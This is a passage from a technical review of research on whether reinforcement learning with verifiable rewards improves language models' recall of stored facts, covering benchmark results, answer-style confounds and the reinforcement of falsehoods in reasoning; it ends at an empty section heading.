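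Training can also make facts harder to reach. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a specialised domain cut a model's exact-match score on TriviaQA from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests, MedMCQA and MMLU, held steady or rose slightly. The paper concludes that the model could still recognise facts it no longer produced. The comparison is loose, because the multiple-choice tests cover different facts and exact matching also penalises changes in wording. But if ordinary fine-tuning can make stored facts harder to reach, another kind of training might restore access to some of them.

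### Rewarding direct answers

Yang and colleagues kept their test of this simple. They prompted the model to answer with a single entity, as concisely as possible and without reasoning first. The reward was 1 if a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, found that the answer meant the same as the reference, and 0 otherwise. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, sampling five answers per question and making eight passes through the training questions.

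They also tried to keep the tested facts out of training. For each test question, they retrieved the ten most similar training questions and used the judge model to check whether any asked for the same property of the same thing. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions and 511 of the 11,313 in TriviaQA. The filter keeps test questions that share only an answer with a training question, such as "Who wrote the Harry Potter books?" and "Who created Hermione Granger?" This leaves a small leak, because a model rewarded for answering "J.K. Rowling" in training might become more likely to give that answer on the test.

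Three other training methods used the same questions. Supervised fine-tuning imitates the reference answers. The DPO baseline pairs each reference answer with the model's most common wrong answer. Rejection sampling draws five answers per question from the current model, keeps one correct answer if there is any, fine-tunes on the kept answers and repeats. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

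| Test and model | Before | Supervised | DPO | Rejection sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 62.4 | 64.4 | 65.2 | 69.9 |
| TriviaQA, OLMo-2-7B | 54.9 | 57.7 | 55.6 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4 | 51.8 | 52.4 | 53.7 | 59.9 |
| Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 36.7 | 46.4 |
| Natural Questions, OLMo-2-7B | 22.8 | 25.4 | 23.1 | 25.3 | 36.9 |
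| Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 23.7 | 22.9 | 27.0 | 34.1 |
| PopQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 23.5 | 29.5 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| PopQA, OLMo-2-7B | 21.1 | 25.7 | 21.3 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 17.0 | 22.1 | 17.8 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| SimpleQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| SimpleQA, OLMo-2-7B | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

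Reinforcement learning added 10.1 points on average, compared with 4.3 for rejection sampling, 2.7 for supervised fine-tuning and 1.0 for DPO. These averages exclude SimpleQA, where no method helped much. The paper's headline figure of about 27% is the average relative gain with SimpleQA included. Supervised fine-tuning quickly raised accuracy on the training questions but barely raised it on the test questions. PPO gave similar results to GRPO on Natural Questions, so the gains don't depend on GRPO. Models of up to 72 billion parameters also improved.

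Making the model more decisive would not have the same effect. Suppose a model dates the hospital's founding to 1738 in 60 of 128 samples and to the correct 1736 in 12. Concentrating probability on its most common answer would only make it say 1738 more often, and a majority vote over many samples would also return 1738. Yang and colleagues found that voting over 32 samples from the untrained models helped very little, and that varying the number of votes from 8 to 64 made no real difference. Reinforcement learning must therefore be making correct answers more likely than wrong ones that were previously more common, on questions that did not appear in training. For that to work, something in the model must already favour the correct answer. The internal signal that the *Inside-Out* classifier detects is a plausible candidate, although these experiments did not test whether training uses it.

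### Which questions the training repairs

If training improves access, it should help most with answers that the model could nearly reach before. Yang and colleagues checked this with their measure of accessibility, the number of correct answers in 128 samples from the untrained model. They then measured the repair rate, which is the share of questions the trained model answered correctly among those the untrained model got wrong by default.

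On Natural Questions, the repair rate rose steeply with the number of correct samples. It was about 52% for questions with 9 to 16 correct samples, a group that would include the founding year in the example above, and about 84% for those with 65 or more. The pattern was the same on TriviaQA. Even among questions with no correct answer in 128 samples, training repaired 6–13%. Without training, one more sample on those questions would be correct perhaps 1% of the time.

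The pass@k curves fit this view because, given enough attempts, the untrained models could usually produce the answers that training had made easy to get. The trained models were right with one or two samples about as often as the untrained models were with 16 or 32. The gap narrowed as the number of samples grew, and most of it had closed by k = 256 on all three datasets.

This is what we would expect if training made stored facts easier to reach. It is harder to explain if training added knowledge, especially since the test facts weren't in the training questions. However, lucky guesses among the 256 attempts make the untrained model seem able to recall more facts than it can.

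### Learning from answers that almost never appear

Yang and colleagues then tested which training questions produce the gain. They sorted those in TriviaQA and Natural Questions by the number of correct answers in 128 samples and trained separate models on equally large subsets. Training on questions with no correct samples, which made up about 18% of the training data, recovered 83% of the gain from the full training set. Questions with 3 to 64 correct samples recovered 70%, and those with 65 or more recovered 31%. Combining the questions with no correct samples and those with 3 to 64 recovered the whole gain. One would expect the 3-to-64 questions to teach the most, because their groups of five answers usually contain both right and wrong ones for GRPO to compare.

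At first sight this looks impossible, because a model can't learn from a reward it never receives. But zero hits in 128 samples doesn't mean the answer has zero probability. If each sample is correct with probability p, the chance of missing 128 times is (1 − p)^128. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/128}\approx 2.3\%$$

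With five answers per question on each of eight passes, training gives the model 40 chances to answer each question correctly. If each answer has probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^40.

| True rate per sample | Chance of no hits in 128 samples | Chance of at least one hit in 40 training samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 5% | 61% |
| 1% | 28% | 33% |
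| 0.5% | 53% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 88% | 4% |

With 10,000 training questions, about 1,800 would have had no hits. If the correct answer had a true rate of 0.5% on each of these, training would still sample it for about 330 of them. The last column also assumes that the model doesn't change during training. In practice, an early hit makes later hits more likely, and training on other questions may too. In the experiment, the average reward on these questions started near zero and climbed steadily.

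GRPO weights these rare correct answers heavily. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, which divides by the group's standard deviation, a single correct answer among five gets an advantage of about +2 and each wrong one about −0.5. When four of the five are correct, each correct answer gets only about +0.5, and when all five are correct, each gets zero. This helps explain why the easiest questions contributed so little.

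This view doesn't fully explain why training on the hardest questions improved answers to other questions. Yang and colleagues think that practice in recalling hard-to-reach facts strengthens recall in general. That is plausible, but they infer it from test scores, not from observing the inside of the model. Some of the rare correct answers may also have been lucky guesses, and rewarding those would teach the model something it hadn't stored.

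### Training on rare facts and testing on common ones

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, separated the training facts from the test facts more strictly. They took questions from PopQA and counted how often each subject and its answer appear near each other in Dolma, a large public text collection. They used only questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong in three separate runs. In the 731 training questions, the subject and answer never appeared together, so these stand in for facts the model had never seen. In the 208 test questions, they appeared together more than 100 times, so the model had presumably seen these facts but couldn't produce them.

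The two sets also covered different kinds of fact. The training questions covered directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors. Almost half of the test questions covered composers, and the rest covered things like parents, capitals and birthplaces. A model couldn't do well on the test by learning which genres or film directors tend to come up in PopQA.

Reinforcement learning on the rare facts raised accuracy on the test questions from 0% to 10.1%, or 21 of the 208. Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions reached 0.96%, or two questions. A larger model in the same family, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rose from 0% to 7.05% with reinforcement learning and to 0.64% with supervised fine-tuning.

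The starting score was 0% partly because of how they chose the questions. A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly will miss it three times in a row 73% of the time, so the model could probably answer some of the test questions occasionally before training. The low score after supervised fine-tuning suggests that this effect was small. The scoring is a bigger concern, because the training reward gave full marks if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in the response, which favours a model that mentions several candidates. If the test was scored the same way, part of the 10.1% could come from longer answers. Dolma is also only a stand-in for Qwen's training data, which isn't public, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are an imperfect measure of what a model has seen.

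They went on to ask which ingredient of reinforcement learning matters, and trained Qwen3-8B in six ways on the same data.

| Training method | Where the training answers come from | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | the dataset | 0.96% |
| Rejection sampling, fixed | the starting model, sampled once | 2.40% |
| GRPO, fixed | the starting model, sampled once | 3.37% |
| GRPO, refreshed each pass | the latest model, once per pass through the data | 7.69% |
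| Rejection sampling, fresh | the current model, for every batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO, fresh | the current model, before every update | 10.1% |

Most of the improvement came from training on fresh answers. Under GRPO, switching from a fixed set of answers to freshly sampled ones added 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 11.1). Rejection sampling, which discards wrong answers, did almost as well as GRPO when its samples were fresh, so learning from wrong answers added little. With only 208 test questions, though, the true difference between the two methods could be four or five points in either direction.

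This seems to conflict with the results of Yang and colleagues, whose rejection sampling achieved less than half the gain from reinforcement learning. They concluded that the model needs to learn from its wrong answers too. But their rejection sampling generated new answers only once per pass through the data, so the two results may differ only because one set of answers was staler. Staleness also matters for claim verifiers, because the offline methods that preceded Chen and colleagues' online recipe trained on a fixed collection of answers, the condition that improved recall least here.

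### Reasoning as a route to stored facts

A model can also recall more of its stored facts if it writes something before it answers. It isn't obvious why this helps with a question like "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?", which doesn't require any working out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Both modes use the same weights, so any additional correct answers with reasoning on must come from facts the model already stores, apart from lucky guesses and the few answers it can deduce.

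Pass@k was higher with reasoning on for all three models and both sets of questions. The gap often widened as k grew, up to 100 samples, and in some cases reasoning nearly doubled the score. So pass@k can rise at large k without any change to the weights.

Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation. The experimenters replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, compared with 27.9% for real reasoning. On EntityQuestions, another set of short factual questions, filler raised accuracy from 45.7% to 55.4%, and real reasoning reached 56.9%. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length of the text matters. Beyond a certain length, more filler stopped helping and eventually lowered accuracy.

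The content of the reasoning matters too, especially when the model has many attempts. Models tend to list related facts before answering, and in the Nepal example Gemini listed the country's kings in order. The experimenters extracted such facts, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with its reasoning switched off. It correctly named the tenth king when given the other nine, but wrongly named the seventh when given filler of the same length. Across all the questions, supplying the facts recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning.

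The related facts have to be right. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, but only 32.2% when at least one was false. False facts and wrong answers are both more common on hard questions, which explains much of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the experimenters compared answers to the same question. Keeping only reasoning that included facts, all of them true, raised accuracy from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions and from 27.9% to 31.3% on the SimpleQA questions.

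This suggests how claim verifiers might improve recall, but the idea is still a conjecture, and *Thinking to Recall* didn't train a model with a verifier. A long answer makes a series of related claims, and each becomes part of the context for the next. A reward for supported claims might lead a model to start with facts it is sure of, which could help it recall others. Checking the reasoning as well, as Ren and colleagues did in *KnowRL*, would encourage this more directly.

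Calderon and colleagues provide a check on whether reasoning recovers stored facts or merely produces better guesses. They used a test of which facts a model encodes. With reasoning, models answered correctly on 40–65% of the facts they encoded but couldn't otherwise recall, and on at most about a fifth of the facts they didn't encode. Reasoning also helped most where direct recall was weakest.

The right instructions can produce some of the same benefit without any training. Zhang and colleagues asked models what medical codes stand for, with four options for each. Code 57.95, for instance, means replacement of a urinary catheter, and it belongs to a range of related procedures within a chapter. When asked to answer directly, DeepSeek-V3 got 54.1% right and DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason, got 77.8%. When instructed to recall the structure of the code and then go through the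 options, DeepSeek-V3 got 71.7% and DeepSeek-R1 got 79.2%. The gap shrank from 23.7 points to 7.5.

Since a prompt can't add facts to the weights, DeepSeek-V3 must have stored much of what it had seemed to lack. This evidence is somewhat weaker because the questions were multiple choice, and a model can rule out wrong options without knowing the right one. The two models may also differ in more than their reinforcement learning. In a harder test on the hierarchy of patent codes, DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 when the path between codes was short and better when it was long. This fits the idea that DeepSeek-R1 had learned to work through a hierarchy step by step, but the test had only 20 questions at each depth.

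Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning to improve this kind of recall directly in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026). They found that models don't reason as well as they could about facts. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions, but it didn't help on mathematics. They suspected that models reason well in mathematics because developers train them on it, so they trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA and rewarded correct final answers.

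Accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, compared with 63.8% when the model was fine-tuned on its own successful reasoning. The trained model's reasoning was slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens instead of 94, but Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in its quality. Before training, the model attributed *Plain Tales from the Hills* to "Abdul Hamid" after some indecisive reasoning. Afterwards, its entire reasoning was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." In cases like this, training seems to have improved recall itself, which is consistent with the gains Yang and colleagues found without any reasoning.

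### Could it just be answer style?

The main objection is that the models may have learned the format of a dataset's answers. A model might have stored the fact that a war ended in 1945 and still be marked wrong because it gave a full sentence, a longer date or two alternatives. If training teaches it to give one short answer at the expected level of detail, its score will rise even though it recalls no more facts than before.

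Some of the gains are clearly of this kind. When Ma and Hewitt scored their model by exact matching, training raised its accuracy on TriviaQA by 27.1 points, from 36.5% to 63.6%. Under a more relaxed measure, in which another model picks out the answer and the reference only has to appear within it, the gain was the 9.9 points given above. Nearly two thirds of the apparent improvement therefore came from the form of the answers. In mathematics, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) similarly attributes most of the gain from short training runs to formatting. Given 64 attempts, the untrained model could solve all 29 of the problems that training had fixed.

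Yang and colleagues used a judge that accepts different wordings, which should remove most of this effect, but their own check suggests that some remained. People accepted 56 of 100 answers from the untrained models and 64 of 100 from the trained ones, while the judge accepted 45 and 59. The judge never accepted an answer that people rejected, so the models hadn't learned to fool it. But it wrongly rejected 11 good answers before training and only 5 afterwards, probably because the trained models' answers were easier to grade. On this sample, that difference accounted for 6 of the judge's 14 points of improvement. The sample is far too small to settle the matter, because the 8-point gain in people's grades has a margin of error of about 14 points.

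One reply is that supervised fine-tuning on the same reference answers should teach their style at least as well as reinforcement learning does. Yet on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, fine-tuning added only 1.4 points on average across the three models, compared with 11.8 for reinforcement learning. On PopQA, however, fine-tuning added 5.3 points, compared with 6.5 for reinforcement learning. PopQA asks about only a few properties, such as genre and occupation, so learning what a typical answer looks like probably helps a lot there.

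Supervised fine-tuning also may not isolate the effect of style, because it can damage recall. After Ma and Hewitt fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on the bare reference answers, it got about 26% of TriviaQA questions right. Before training, with its reasoning suppressed, it had got 45% right. A method that improves a model's style while making it guess more could show little net gain even if style mattered a lot.

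An experiment with a stricter reward also gives some support to the first reply. Yang and colleagues rewarded only exact matches with the reference on Natural Questions, which puts the most pressure on wording, and accuracy rose by just 1.4 to 3.7 points. It rose by 12.7 to 16.2 points when the judge provided the reward. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the rarity of exact matches, which left the model with few rewards to learn from. They may well be right, in which case the experiment is weaker evidence about style than it first appears.

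The other common reply is that the gains carry over to new datasets. Yang and colleagues trained models on one set of questions and tested them on another, again removing shared facts, and found gains for nearly every pair that didn't involve SimpleQA. This would be stronger evidence if the datasets had very different styles, but all of them call for a short answer that names one thing, and style seems to carry over quite well. After training on TriviaQA alone, Ma and Hewitt's model gained 12.2 points on Natural Questions under exact matching but only 4.2 under the relaxed measure. The relaxed gain is better evidence of improved recall. It was smaller on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts (2.1 points), and on SimpleQA (0.6 points, not statistically significant).

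Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, found even less transfer when they tried the method of Yang and colleagues in a different setting. They trained on HotpotQA and supplied a few related facts with each question, leaving out any that contained the answer. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B changed by less than half a point on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, and Qwen3-8B gained about one point on each. Too little training could explain the weak transfer, since they made only one pass through the data, compared with eight in the original, and the gain on HotpotQA itself was also small.

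Their own method transferred better than ordinary GRPO. In its first stage, the model writes down facts that might connect the question to its answer, a frozen copy of the original model tries to answer with their help, and the reward depends on whether the copy succeeds. In the second stage, the model learns to answer by itself. After training only on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B went from 51.2% to 59.5% on TriviaQA and from 28.3% to 33.2% on Natural Questions, with reasoning allowed both before and after training. Ordinary GRPO scored 52.5% and 28.0%. A judge model graded the answers by meaning, and both kinds of training rewarded short answers that matched the reference, so answer style alone doesn't easily explain the difference.

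No experiment has yet taught the model only style. One could show the untrained model a few sample questions and answers in the prompt, or train it only on facts it already recalls reliably, and see how much of the gain appears. Yang and colleagues came closest by training on easy questions, which the untrained model already answered correctly in at least half of its samples. These questions show the expected form of answer as well as any others, and training on them recovered 31% of the full gain. Style could still account for more than that, because GRPO learns nothing from a question when all five answers are right.

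## The view that training stores new content, true or false

With GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a question when all five answers are wrong. This is the main obstacle to the idea that reinforcement learning can teach a model facts it never had, because the model is unlikely to produce such a fact. But a verifier brings in information from outside the model, so the model could learn a new fact by guessing it and having the verifier confirm it. Rewards also reinforce everything else in a successful answer, and some of that may be false.

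### Why an answer has to appear before training can reinforce it

A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, known as a logit, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The mathematics is simplest for a model that chooses from a fixed list of whole answers, with one logit for each. For this case, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the expected push that one training step exerts on the logit of answer a:

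$$\frac{\partial\,\bar r}{\partial\theta(a)}=\pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a)-\bar r\bigr)$$

Here θ(a) is the answer's logit, π(a) is its current probability, r(a) is its reward, and r̄ is the average reward of the model's answers. The part in brackets is the answer's advantage.

Suppose the correct year gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets 0. If the model gives the correct year half of the time, the push is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it gives the correct year 2% of the time, the push is about 0.02, and at 0.01% the push is about 0.0001. A rare correct answer has a large advantage, but the push is small because the model so seldom gives that answer.

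The best answer is even harder to reinforce when a more common answer is nearly as good. In one of Mei and colleagues' examples, three answers have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the model initially gives them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. Training then pushes up the second-best answer more than four times as strongly as the best one. In claim-verifier training, "in the eighteenth century" could similarly crowd out "in 1736", because the verifier would mark both as supported and the model is far more likely to produce the vague one.

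Mei and colleagues prove that exact updates of this kind eventually reach the best answer. After t steps, the remaining shortfall in reward is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best answer has during training. If c is ten times lower, the bound is a hundred times higher. Real training is less favourable still, because it estimates each update from a handful of samples, and the update can't single out the correct year if it isn't among them. Penalizing a wrong year frees some probability, but most of it goes to answers that were already likely.

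This limit is practical rather than absolute because, as *The Invisible Leash* (2025) points out, softmax gives every possible answer some probability. Drawing more samples improves the chance of finding a correct answer, but *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) notes that extra training passes over a fixed collection of answers can't add a missing one. Real models also use the same weights for every question, so training on one question can raise the probability of an unsampled answer to another. That may be how training repaired some held-out facts for which none of 128 samples had been correct.

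### Learning from a lucky guess

Suppose a model has no idea when a hospital opened and picks a year at random from 50 plausible ones. Each sample has a 2% chance of being right. Yang and colleagues sampled 40 answers to each question over the whole of training, and the chance of at least one hit in 40 is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{40}\approx 55\%$$

When the model guesses the right year, GRPO reinforces that answer strongly because the other four answers in the group are wrong. The model is then more likely to give that year in the next pass, where it can earn another reward. By the end of training, it might state the year reliably. It would then have learned a fact that wasn't in its weights before, even though the only feedback it received was whether its guesses were right.

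Among 1,000 such questions, about 550 would get at least one hit. If a single hit stored the year in the weights, accuracy on these questions would rise from 2% to 55%. But accuracy on hospitals that didn't appear in training would stay near 2%, because knowing when one hospital opened is almost no help in guessing when another did. Lucky guesses could explain large gains on training questions, but not the gains that Yang and colleagues found on held-out facts. The model could still learn something general, such as that most hospitals in the dataset opened in the nineteenth century. If this halved the number of plausible years, accuracy on new hospitals would rise to 4%.

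A model that guesses at random among 50 possible years has a 92% chance of giving the right one at least once in 128 samples, which makes the year look accessible. Partly for this reason, Yang and colleagues excluded questions with only one or two correct answers from their comparison of training subsets.

A model can guess a musician's genre fairly easily because there are few plausible answers, but it has almost no chance of guessing the name of an obscure founder because there are so many.

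| Equally likely answers | Chance of a hit in 40 samples | Chance of a hit in 4 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 34% |
| 50 | 55% | 8% |
| 500 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.8% | 0.08% |

The last column shows the chance of a hit in one group of four answers, the group size that Chen and colleagues used with their claim verifier. Even a hit changes the reward for a long answer only slightly. Suppose each answer makes 20 claims, and the other 19 are each right half of the time. Getting the year right raises precision by 0.05, but chance variation in the other claims typically moves it by about 0.11. An answer with the correct year would still score below its group's average about a third of the time, and the update would then make that year less likely.

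The bigger problem is that a reward based on precision teaches the model to leave out such unlikely guesses, which leaves no lucky ones to reward. A right-or-wrong reward on short questions penalizes a wrong guess no more than an "I don't know", so the model can keep guessing. Learning new facts through lucky guesses is therefore more plausible in the short-question experiments than in claim-verifier training.

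A verifier's mistakes can be easier to learn than its correct verdicts. Take the model that gives the wrong year, 1738, in 60 of 128 samples and the correct year, 1736, in 12. If the search turns up a page with the wrong date and the verifier accepts both years, the average reward is 0.56. By Mei and colleagues' formula, the push toward 1738 is about 0.21 and toward 1736 about 0.04. The wrong date gets five times the reinforcement because the model already produces it five times as often.

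### Falsehoods that the reward reinforces

A model can also store falsehoods that no verifier checked. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied models that reason before answering a short question. The reward depended on the final answer, but GRPO reinforces the reasoning along with it. In their illustration, a model correctly answers "Mount Everest", but its reasoning puts the mountain in Arizona and gives its height as 3,000 metres. The whole response, including these errors, receives a positive reward.

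The experiments used six open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen and Olmo families. The questions came from TriviaQA and from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset about stories and articles, which the models first studied through further pretraining. For each dataset, the models trained on about 3,600 questions, with eight sampled responses to each.

The researchers took training questions that had both correct and incorrect responses among the eight, and picked a correct one at random for each question. GPT-4.1-mini then found a false statement in that response's reasoning, checking against the original story or a web search. One of the researchers checked 200 of the TriviaQA statements by hand and found that 98% were false. Each statement became a multiple-choice question with the falsehood as one of four options. For the Everest example, the question would be "Where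 is Mount Everest located?", with Arizona among the options.

They saved eight versions of the model, called checkpoints, at equal intervals during training. The memorization score for a falsehood h is how much more often the model chooses it after the update that rewarded it:

$$m(h)=\frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T}a(M_j,h)\;-\;a(M_p,h)$$

Here M_p is the last checkpoint before that update, M_T is the final checkpoint, and a is 1 if the model picks the falsehood and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging over all the later checkpoints makes a brief effect count for less.

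As a control, Atmakuru and Goyal collected falsehoods in the same way from 1,000 questions the models never trained on. Averaged over the six models and two datasets, the models became 4.83 points more likely to choose falsehoods that training had reinforced, but only 0.17 points more likely to choose the controls. The increase ranged from 3.2 to 6.9 points across the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The models also assigned a higher probability to the false statements themselves, so the effect isn't just a product of the multiple-choice format.

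This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can store particular statements in the weights, because if training had only made the models more confident in general, they would also have become more likely to choose the control falsehoods. A second control suggests that the reward is the cause, since falsehoods from responses with a wrong final answer lost about 1.1 points on average. That loss is much smaller than the gain for the falsehoods that training strengthened.

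It is less clear that the falsehoods were new to the models. Just before the relevant update, the models already chose the false option 74% of the time on QuALITY and 40% on TriviaQA, compared with 25% for random guessing. So training often strengthened an error the model was already inclined to make. Choosing an option is also easier than producing the statement unprompted, and Atmakuru and Goyal don't claim that free-form errors rose by the same amount. Still, the strengthened falsehoods could displace correct answers. In a sample of 200 TriviaQA questions, 39 happened to include the true answer among the options. On those 39, over one pass through the training data, the models went from choosing the true answer 27 times to 15, and from choosing the falsehood 8 times to 14.

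Retracting a false statement later in the reasoning didn't keep the model from memorizing it. In a separate TriviaQA analysis, retracted falsehoods had a memorization score of 3.8 points, compared with 3.9 for those that weren't retracted, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. This is probably because GRPO reinforces the error just as strongly as the correction.

The effect was largest on hard questions, probably because GRPO gives extra weight to rare correct responses, including the false statements in them. Yang and colleagues found that the hardest questions contribute most to improved recall, so choosing training questions to improve recall could also lead models to store more errors, at least if they reason first.

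Training also made the models less likely to reject the reinforced falsehoods. When Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above", the models chose it 7.2 points less often after training than before. There was no consistent change for the control falsehoods. Suppression depends on a model's ability to recognise doubtful claims, and reinforcing a false statement seems to make the model less able to recognise that statement as doubtful.

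The falsehoods generally persisted through a second pass over the training data. Training with PPO instead of GRPO gave similar scores. A KL penalty, which discourages drift from the starting model, lowered the average score on QuALITY only from 5.7 to 5.1 points. But its weight was just 0.001, which was too weak in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, and Atmakuru and Goyal didn't test a stronger one.

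### What a verifier that reads only the answer would miss

This experiment did not use a claim verifier, but the result matters for Chen and colleagues' method, in which the model reasons first and the verifier checks only the answer. A false claim in the answer lowers the reward, but one in the reasoning does so only if it leads the model to write a worse answer.

Suppression might even make this worse. Suppose the model's reasoning wrongly states that the hospital opened in 1738, notes that the date is uncertain, and leaves it out of the answer. The omission raises the answer's precision, and if the answer scores above its group's average, the update reinforces the whole response, including the false date in the reasoning. The model would learn to leave the date out while also strengthening its association between the hospital and the wrong date. The verifier would score its answers as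 more accurate, and the error would appear only when someone asked for the date directly. No one seems to have tested whether this happens.

There is reason to expect a weaker effect than in Atmakuru and Goyal's experiment. *Thinking to Recall* found that false reasoning tends to lead to wrong answers, so many false claims would end up in low-scoring responses and lose probability. This helps least with false claims that the model makes in its reasoning but leaves out of its answer, because those can't lower the score. Such claims may be common, since between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the correct responses that Atmakuru and Goyal examined contained a falsehood.

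*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of reasoning in general with a related result. Rewarding final answers can make flawed reasoning more common if it sometimes leads to the right answer and the model being trained starts out poor.

The obvious remedy is to check the reasoning too, as *KnowRL* does. Atmakuru and Goyal explain why this is difficult. Reasoning is long, so checking every claim takes a lot of work, and it isn't always clear where one claim ends and another begins. Retracted statements are a harder problem. A passage that suggests a wrong date and then corrects it is accurate as a whole, but the wrong date does as much damage as one left uncorrected. Penalising every false statement might prevent that damage, but it could also discourage the model from considering alternatives and correcting itself.

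### Inserting the correct answer

If the model can't produce a new fact by itself, the trainer can add it to the group of sampled responses. *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRIN that does this. The model first learns facts from a set of documents by supervised fine-tuning. It then writes questions and reference answers while it can see the documents. In the final stage, it answers each question eight times from memory, and the reference answer joins the group as a ninth response.

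With a right-or-wrong reward, if all eight of the model's answers are wrong, the reference answer has an advantage of 8/9 and each wrong answer has −1/9. If four of the eight are right, the reference answer's advantage falls to 4/9, and if all eight are right, it is zero. Training therefore reinforces the reference answer most when the model lacks the fact, and not at all once the model has learned it.

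Earlier methods also mixed outside answers into the group, but they multiplied the update by the ratio of the answer's probability under the current model to its probability under whatever produced it. For an unknown fact this ratio is tiny, which brings back the obstacle in Mei and colleagues' formula. Hou and colleagues drop the ratio, so their update for the reference answer is ordinary supervised learning, weighted by the advantage.

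The experiments tested Qwen3-4B on 776 documents containing information new to the model, including some Wikipedia pages created after its training data ended, and on 252 rewritten pages that contradict its original answers. The questions asked for one fact, several facts, or a conclusion drawn from several facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except in the last column, which shows how often the original answer appeared in at least one of five samples.

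| Training of Qwen3-4B | New: one fact | New: several facts | New: inference | Contradicted: average | Old belief returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 89.9 |
| Self-Tuning, the best supervised baseline | 54.5 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 24.6 | 38.1 |
| GRIN's questions, supervised only | 27.6 | 5.5 | 9.3 | 19.4 | 39.6 |
| GRIN's questions, ordinary GRPO | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 14.2 | 24.9 |
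| GRIN's questions, earlier mixing method | 35.2 | 9.6 | 16.4 | 29.6 | 32.0 |
| GRIN | 52.5 | 21.2 | 31.7 | 43.7 | 24.1 |

GRIN recalled single facts about as well as the best supervised method and was much better at using them. It scored 31.7% on inference questions, close to the 36.6% that the untrained model scored when given the document. The supervised baselines stopped improving after about 15 passes through the data and still trailed GRIN after 50. On Llama-3.2-3B, however, GRIN averaged only 30.5% on the contradicted pages, compared with 27.2% for Self-Tuning.

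The model trained with ordinary GRPO did worse on the new facts than the untrained model, even though it had first had a round of supervised learning. A lack of rewards can't fully explain this, because GRPO wouldn't change the model when every answer in a group got the same score. The reward also gave points for the right format and for sharing words with the reference, so a wrong answer could still earn some. Training may have improved the form of the answers while making them less accurate.

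GRIN shows that reinforcement learning can store new facts if someone supplies them. An ordinary claim verifier retrieves evidence but passes on only its verdicts. A system could in principle use that evidence to write a corrected answer and add it to the group. *FLAME* gives some reason for caution, since training on answers written with retrieved documents made its model less accurate. However, that training was offline and lacked a pull towards the reference that fades as the model learns. GRIN also needed a KL penalty weight of 5, rather than the typical 0.01 to 0.1, because learning the new facts changed the model so much early on. Hou and colleagues tested only models of 3 and 4 billion parameters and one round of new facts, and they don't report what the models forgot.

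Supervised training can also produce usable knowledge if the examples are varied enough. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models of 4 and 8 billion parameters learned facts either from one repeated sentence or from restatements, questions and implications. Models trained on the repeated sentence often got close to the right answer without being exact, and they scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. A fact that a model learns by guessing in response to a single prompt might be more like one learned from a repeated sentence, and so hard to use elsewhere.

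### The cost of learning unfamiliar facts

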